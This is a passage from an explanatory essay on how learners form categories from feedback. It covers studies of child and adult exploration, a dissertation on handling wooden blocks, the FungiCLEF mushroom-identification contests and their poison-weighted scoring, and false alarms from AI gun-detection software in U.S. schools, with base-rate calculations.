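That correlation could mean only that brighter children do more of both. The fourth study addressed this by giving each age group the kind of evidence that the other typically produced. Each group then learned as the other usually does. So adults can learn the true rule, and they fail because they stop collecting the evidence for it.

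In the fourth study, adults also learned what a child learns without taking a child's risks, since seeing the right evidence was enough. This suggests that the benefit of exploring comes from the cases it uncovers, and that a teacher could produce the same benefit by supplying those cases.

Children may try every object because making something happen is fun, and learn the rule as a side effect. Such exploration would still protect them from the trap, but only for objects that do something interesting.

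More exploration does not always help. Association for Psychological Science's *Children’s Preference for Learning Could Help Create Curious AI* describes an experiment at a natural history museum in Berlin, where visitors played ten games like Minesweeper, with 25 clicks in each to find rewards hidden under tiles. Tiles with similar rewards lay close together, so a good tile was a reliable guide to its neighbours. Children tried more different tiles, while adults stayed near the good ones they had found and scored higher. Trusting resemblance was the right strategy in this game, although it was the mistake in the learning trap.

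Liquin and Gopnik note that few studies have directly compared exploration across ages, and that adults explore well when the situation calls for it. An adult who avoids blue packages is probably curious but believes there is nothing left to find out.

### Picking the object up

A learner can also approach an object to inspect it, as the robots did when they lifted and shook containers. In *Grounding Concepts*, a dissertation at Arizona State University, Crawford (2014) tested whether handling objects helps adults learn a category that is hard to distinguish by sight.

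The objects were 20 wooden blocks with handles, 2 to 11 inches long and 1 to 4 inches wide. Half of the 280 students had to sort them by width alone, with the boundary at 2.5 inches. The other half had to use a harder rule based on whether a block's length and width added up to more than 9 inches. Blocks on one side of this boundary also took more effort to turn by the handle, so someone who held the blocks could replace the complex visual rule with a simple one about how heavy a block felt.

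Some students only looked at the blocks. Others looked at them after hearing that they were children's toys, imagined moving them by the handle, or picked them up. Each group had 35 students for each rule. The students sorted all 20 blocks six times and found out after every answer whether it was right.

Crawford scored each student by the first round in which they made at most half as many errors as in the previous round, comparing the first round with chance performance. Students who never did this scored 7. The table gives the average scores, with lower scores meaning faster learning.

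| Instructions | Width rule | Length and width rule |
|---|---|---|
| Look | 1.83 | 3.40 |
| Look, told they were toys | 1.69 | 4.11 |
| Imagine moving the block | 1.29 | 3.66 |
| Pick the block up | 1.74 | 2.74 |

Students who picked up the blocks learned the harder rule soonest, but the instructions had no significant effect on the average number of errors. When Crawford combined the students who held the blocks with those who imagined holding them, their advantage over the rest in the table's measure fell just short of significance (p = 0.060). A comparison of statistical models also slightly favoured the one in which the instructions made no difference. Crawford describes the benefit as minor.

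Even that conclusion may be too strong. On the harder rule, the two groups that only looked at the blocks differed by 0.71 rounds, although the only difference in their treatment was whether someone had called the blocks toys. That gap is larger than the 0.66 rounds by which the students who picked the blocks up beat the better of these groups. The measure can also miss gradual learning, because a student who improved steadily from 10 errors to 4 without ever halving the errors in one step would score 7, the same as someone who learned nothing.

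The students' explanations are more informative. Many of those who held the blocks said they had sorted them by weight or by how hard they were to turn, while few of the others did. So handling gave some students a new cue, but many didn't notice it or didn't use it. As with the blue tits, access to a useful cue didn't ensure that learners relied on it.

Crawford suggests that the blocks gave a weak signal because they differed only in how easy they were to move. He contrasts this with a 1984 experiment by William Warren, in which people of different heights judged from pictures whether they could climb stairs. Their answers depended on the height of the step relative to their leg length. A step that is too high can't be climbed at all, and people have years of practice with stairs. They can see at a glance what trying to climb would lead to, although the experiment doesn't show how they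 learned this.

The Arizona State experiment tested an extra source of information, since an experimenter still told the students each block's category. It also used the same 20 blocks throughout, so it can't show whether handling some blocks would have helped students classify new ones by sight.

### Which mistakes get corrected

The timing of feedback affects which kinds of rules people can learn. Crawford describes a 2003 study by Maddox, Ashby and Bohil, who delayed the feedback in a sorting task by 2.5, 5 or 10 seconds. The delay made no difference to people learning a rule about one feature, but it clearly hindered those learning a rule that combined two. Natural consequences often take much longer than 10 seconds to appear, as with the illness caused by a poisonous mushroom. This is another reason to expect people who learn from them to settle on a single conspicuous feature, although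 a laboratory task with abstract figures may be a poor guide to how people learn about illness.

Selective feedback is a more basic problem, because a bird that rejects a harmless insect never learns that the insect was harmless. A learner that relies on its own experience will therefore keep narrowing the range of things it approaches until nothing in that range hurts it, and then it has no reason to change. Its category can still be badly wrong, but all the remaining errors are harmless things that it avoids and so never tests.

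Whether consequences sharpen a category therefore depends on whether the look-alike attracts the learner or keeps the learner away. When a bad thing resembles a good one, as when a toxic mushroom looks edible, the learner tries it. A learner who survives discovers the mistake and has a reason to look for another cue. But if a good thing resembles a bad one, such as a hoverfly or a blue circle, the learner avoids it, doesn't discover the mistake, and keeps judging by appearance.

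Toys and ornaments also mostly attract children, and trying them usually does no harm, so a child disappointed by a foam hammer may look more closely at the next one. With real guns and wasps, it is safest to avoid anything that looks like one, but a learner who does so never finds out which look-alikes are harmless. The learner then has to find out from others, such as an animal that eats the hoverfly first or a person who says what was in the package.

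## Similar species and false alarms in systems in use

*Overview of FungiCLEF 2024* (Picek, Šulc and Matas, 2024) describes a service that helps people identify mushrooms from phone photographs. It comes from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, a website where amateurs record what they find. The service returns a list of probable species, and the user makes the final choice between look-alikes by comparing the specimen with reference photographs and descriptions.

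FungiCLEF, a series of contests in recognising fungi, also uses photographs from the Atlas. Experts check the species of every specimen, but not always from the photograph. *Transfer Learning and Mixup for Fine-Grained Few-Shot Fungi Classification* (2025) notes that accurate identification often requires a microscope. Some errors in these contests may therefore be unavoidable when working from the picture alone.

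### Charging more for dangerous mistakes

The 2024 contest gave teams 295,938 training photographs of 1,604 species, along with the place, date, habitat and the material each fungus grew on. The test covered 1,398 species, and 649 of them did not appear in the training data. For these, the right answer was "unknown", so a system lost points if it labeled a new species as a familiar look-alike.

One score was the share of wrong answers. Another counted only confusions between poisonous species and the rest, which the contest called edible. Calling a poisonous mushroom edible carried a penalty of 100 points, and calling an edible one poisonous carried a penalty of 1. These are the same stakes as in the earlier calculation for a mushroom picker, so a system should answer "edible" only when it is about 99 per cent sure. The official ranking used the sum of the two scores.

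The table gives selected results. A team could enter a different system for each column.

| Team | Wrong answers (%) | Average cost of poison confusions |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Etheredge | 24.0 | 0.082 |
| TingTing1999 | 27.5 | 0.438 |
| IES (overall winner) | 27.6 | 0.081 |
| upupup | 37.7 | 0.072 |
| Organisers' baseline | 50.0 | 0.651 |

The team with the lowest penalty score, upupup, had far more wrong answers than the other leading teams. It trained its network to reduce the expected penalty and treated a specimen as an unknown species when the network's probabilities were spread over many names. IES used a vision transformer and added a rule that blocked any answer naming an edible species when there was a significant chance that the specimen was poisonous.

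The penalty combines both kinds of confusion, but we can still work out limits on the dangerous kind. In 10,000 observations, IES would lose 810 points. That could mean as many as eight poisonous mushrooms called edible, or none and 810 edible ones called poisonous. The baseline would lose 6,510 points and get 5,000 answers wrong. Even if every wrong answer lost it one point, 1,510 points would be unaccounted for, and a dangerous confusion loses only 99 more points than a harmless one. The baseline must therefore have made at least 15 dangerous mistakes, so IES made at most about half as many.

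It's less clear whether the scoring taught any network to tell poisonous species from edible ones. The rule IES added only changes how the system handles uncertain cases. TingTing1999 had almost the same share of wrong answers as IES but more than five times the cost, which suggests that much of the difference in cost came from handling uncertain cases rather than from recognising species better. Training on expected cost, as upupup did, could also change the features a network learns. To find out, the organisers would have to compare networks trained with and without the cost, and count how many edible mushrooms each rejects when both make the same number of dangerous mistakes.

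A system that labeled every mushroom poisonous would receive a penalty of at most 1 point per mushroom. One team's entry averaged a higher penalty, 1.604, although the team had technical trouble with its submissions and did much better after the contest closed.

### Rare species and lists of five

The 2025 contest dropped the penalty for errors involving poisonous species. Janouskova, Matas and Picek (2025), in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2025*, report that it focused on rare fungi, with one to four training observations for each of 2,427 species. A system could name five species for each specimen and scored if the correct one was among them.

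The winner succeeded on 78.9 per cent of the test observations, compared with 26.7 per cent for the better of two simple baselines. *Few-Shot Fungi Classification with Prototypical Networks Using Multiple Pretrained Embedding Models* (Etheredge, 2025) describes a system that combined the embeddings from three networks pretrained on other pictures. A small additional network, trained partly with a contrastive loss, learned to separate the species. The system averaged the results for each species and matched a new specimen to the nearest averages. It also used several cropped, flipped and rotated versions of each test photograph. Without these versions, accuracy in one comparison fell from 63 to 37.3 per cent.

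This method used only the photographs. Other teams improved their results by also using information about the surroundings, such as habitat, and one of them went from 30 to 45.8 per cent. Habitat can separate two species that look the same in a photograph, but it can also mislead a picker in a new country, as the Russian neighbours' rules did in Princeton.

One team found that its system always misidentified a small set of species, and that most of its errors were between members of the same genus or family.

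A list of five possible species suits an expert who will check each name. It is much less useful to someone deciding whether to eat a specimen, because the same list can contain both edible and poisonous species. That person could reject any specimen with a poisonous species on its list, but even the winning system omitted the correct species for about a fifth of the specimens. A useful test of a phone app would therefore report how often it suggests only edible species for a poisonous specimen, and what users do next. The contests measure neither, and they score research systems, although their photographs come from people who use such services.

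General vision-language models did badly. One team scored 45.4 per cent with a specialised system, but in its tests Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 13.6 per cent, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 6.2 per cent and Mistral Medium 3 scored 3.1 per cent. Five random guesses among 2,427 species would succeed about 0.2 per cent of the time, so all three models did better than chance. Janouskova and colleagues conclude that such models lack the fine visual detail that the task requires.

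The scores are also consistent with a simpler explanation. The specialised systems had trained on the contest's species, while the general models answered from a prompt alone, and a model can't name a rare fungus that barely appeared in its training data, however well it detects visual details. Giving the model a photograph of a specimen and reference photographs of two closely related species would test more directly whether it can tell them apart visually. All three models date from the first half of 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to models released since then. The contest has no newer figures because LifeCLEF, the event that hosts it, lists no fungi challenge among its five for 2026.

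### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

Contests report every answer a system gives. With security software, the public mostly hears about the answers that brought the police.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert software that searches security camera images for guns raised an alarm at Kenwood High School in Maryland. A 16-year-old student had been eating Doritos and was sitting outside the school with friends. He told The Baltimore Banner that several police officers later pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, and that they found only the Doritos bag.

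Two groups had already reviewed the picture and disagreed about it. Omnilert's staff verified the alarm because, in the company's words, the image "closely resembled a gun being held". They forwarded it to the school district, whose safety staff decided there was no gun. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
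| 7:04 p.m. | The software's alert goes out for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | District safety staff and a police department official cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon |

Principals also received alerts, for information only. The Baltimore Banner reports that 15 people received this one. The principal opened it from a text message and enlarged the picture. Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and found that a user who did this on a phone could overlook the message cancelling the alert. By the time the officers arrived, they were acting on a report of an armed person rather than on the picture that had prompted it.

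The district retrained its staff. The inspector general recommended that it reconsider how many people receive alerts. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general also warned that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team. In November 2026, four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). No court has yet ruled on their allegations about how the police treated them.

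Omnilert also raised a false alarm at Parkville High School, in the same county as Kenwood. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1267* records that staff moved students to a supervised area while police searched the school and found no weapon.

### A clarinet in Florida

In December 2025, a student carrying a clarinet set off an alarm at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* (Jacobs) reports that the school went into a "code red" lockdown and police responded. The detection software came from ZeroEyes, whose analysts are supposed to confirm every detection before they notify anyone. They presumably judged that the clarinet was a gun or that they couldn't rule one out, but their reasons aren't public.

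The principal told parents there had been no threat and asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. The student may therefore have been holding the clarinet like a rifle. If so, part of the resemblance came from the pose, and the same clarinet on a music stand might not have raised an alarm.

Whether an alarm counts as false also depends on what the school wants to know. ZeroEyes (2026) presents an alert about a plastic water gun at a Californian school as a benefit of its product, because the school bans such toys. The head of security in Charles County says his district has had no false positives, but he also describes contacting parents when the software flags children playing with toy weapons. A toy gun is a correct detection when the school is deciding whether staff should take a look, but a false acceptance when it is deciding whether to send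 armed police. The reviewers face much the same problem as the children who couldn't tell real guns from toys in photographs.

Missed guns matter as well as false alarms. In January 2025, a student with a pistol killed a 16-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville while Omnilert's gun-detection software was running. The company told Undark that no camera running the software had a view of the drawn weapon (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026). The system failed to protect the students, but the shooting doesn't show how well the software distinguishes guns from look-alikes, because the gun never appeared in an image the software could check.

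### Rarely wrong and mostly false

A gun detector can be right about almost every picture and still raise mostly false alarms, because it checks so many pictures and so few contain guns. Baltimore County's software, for example, covers more than 7,000 cameras.

If the software checks one picture per second from each of 7,000 cameras for ten hours a day, it checks 252 million pictures a day. If it raises a false alarm for only one in 100 million pictures without a gun, it would produce about 2.5 false alarms a day, or 454 in a school year of 180 days. If one gun comes into view during the year and the software has a 90 per cent chance of detecting it, we expect 0.9 true alarms, so only about one alarm in 500 would be true.

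The alarms could then go to a reviewer who rejects 99 per cent of the false ones and passes 95 per cent of the true ones, followed by a second reviewer who is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes.

| Stage | False alarms per year | True alarms per year | Share that are true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 454 | 0.90 | 0.2 |
| After one reviewer | 4.5 | 0.86 | 16 |
| After two reviewers | 0.045 | 0.81 | 95 |

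With a single careful reviewer, about five out of six police calls would still be for harmless objects. A second reviewer would prevent most of these calls if the two reviewers' errors were independent. That is doubtful, because both see the same image, and an object that looks like a gun to one person is more likely to look like a gun to the next. At Kenwood, the second review did reject the alarm, but the police came anyway because the principal hadn't seen the result.

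The assumption of one picture per second is low. Omnilert advertises that a standard graphics card can check 55 cameras at 15 pictures per second. The higher rate wouldn't produce 15 times as many alarms, because pictures taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical and the software will tend to get them all right or all wrong. But checking more pictures does make the software more likely both to detect a gun and to mistake a crisp packet for one when the angle is misleading.

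The inspector general found that Omnilert's software had sent Baltimore County staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1 per cent of them required contacting the police. The rest were not necessarily all false alarms, because some may have been for toy guns that staff were glad to know about. Calculating an error rate per picture would also require the number of pictures checked, and the figures leave out any guns that the software missed.

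A company could reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence before the software raises an alert, but the software would then miss more guns. A strict threshold was easy to justify for mushrooms because someone who refuses a good one loses only a meal. The equivalent mistake in gun detection is a false alarm, which can put a frightened teenager in front of armed officers. The case for accepting many false alarms therefore depends on reviewers stopping nearly all of them before anyone responds.

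### What made the bag look like a gun

Omnilert blamed the alarm on the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way the student was holding it. The inspector general's report attributed the alarm to the movement, position and angle of the student's hand, not to the bag. It described an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip or pocket. The student, who saw the picture, said it looked like a bag of chips. The Baltimore Banner reports that Omnilert declined to release the picture, citing its privacy policy.

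Both official explanations describe what a person notices in the image, which may not be what the network used. If nearly every gun in the training pictures is in somebody's hand, a network could rely on a certain grip as a shortcut for detecting guns. The clarinet and the crisp packet would both fit that explanation, but they would also fit a network that relies on dark, narrow shapes. The experiments on cues suggest a test: edit the picture either to remove the bag from the student's hand or to change only the bag's colours, and see which change stops the alarm. That requires the picture and the software, neither of which is available to the public.

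The student's family suspects that the software flagged him because he is Black. The inspector general found no bias, and the district says that alerts are based on objects, not individuals. This answers the charge that the software targets Black students, but a system that doesn't use race could still make more errors for some of them if, for example, a dark object stands out less against darker skin. One incident can't settle the question either way; that would require comparing alarm rates for different groups of students in similar situations.

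### Whether the software learns from its false alarms

The "retraining" often mentioned in reports about Kenwood is of staff, not software. Neither the district's statement nor the inspector general's published findings say that a cancelled alert changes the software. ZeroEyes (2026) mentions a proprietary dataset of millions of images but doesn't explain whether the dataset includes its analysts' corrections. Either company may well reuse cancelled alerts for training, since each one supplies a hard negative from the same cameras the software will keep using.

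Such corrections would give the network selective feedback, because reviewers see only the pictures that the software flags. They can correct false alarms but not missed guns. Training on cancelled alerts alone would therefore teach the network to raise fewer alarms but do almost nothing to help it catch more guns. To get examples of missed guns, a company could stage tests with replica guns in front of the cameras, or have people check a random sample of pictures that raised no alarm. The random sample would rarely turup a missed gun, because almost none of the pictures would contain a gun.

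At Kenwood, Omnilert's staff judged that the picture showed a gun, and the district's staff cancelled the alert a minute or two later. The picture's label would therefore depend on whose judgment was used in the training data. The search showed that the student had no gun, and a network could learn from that outcome too, but only if someone reported it for use in training.

The Atlas of Danish Fungi has a fuller feedback loop. Its users submit whatever they find, experts check the species, and the checked observations become training data. Experts can therefore correct the software when it labels a poisonous mushroom edible or an edible one poisonous, provided the finder uploads the photograph.
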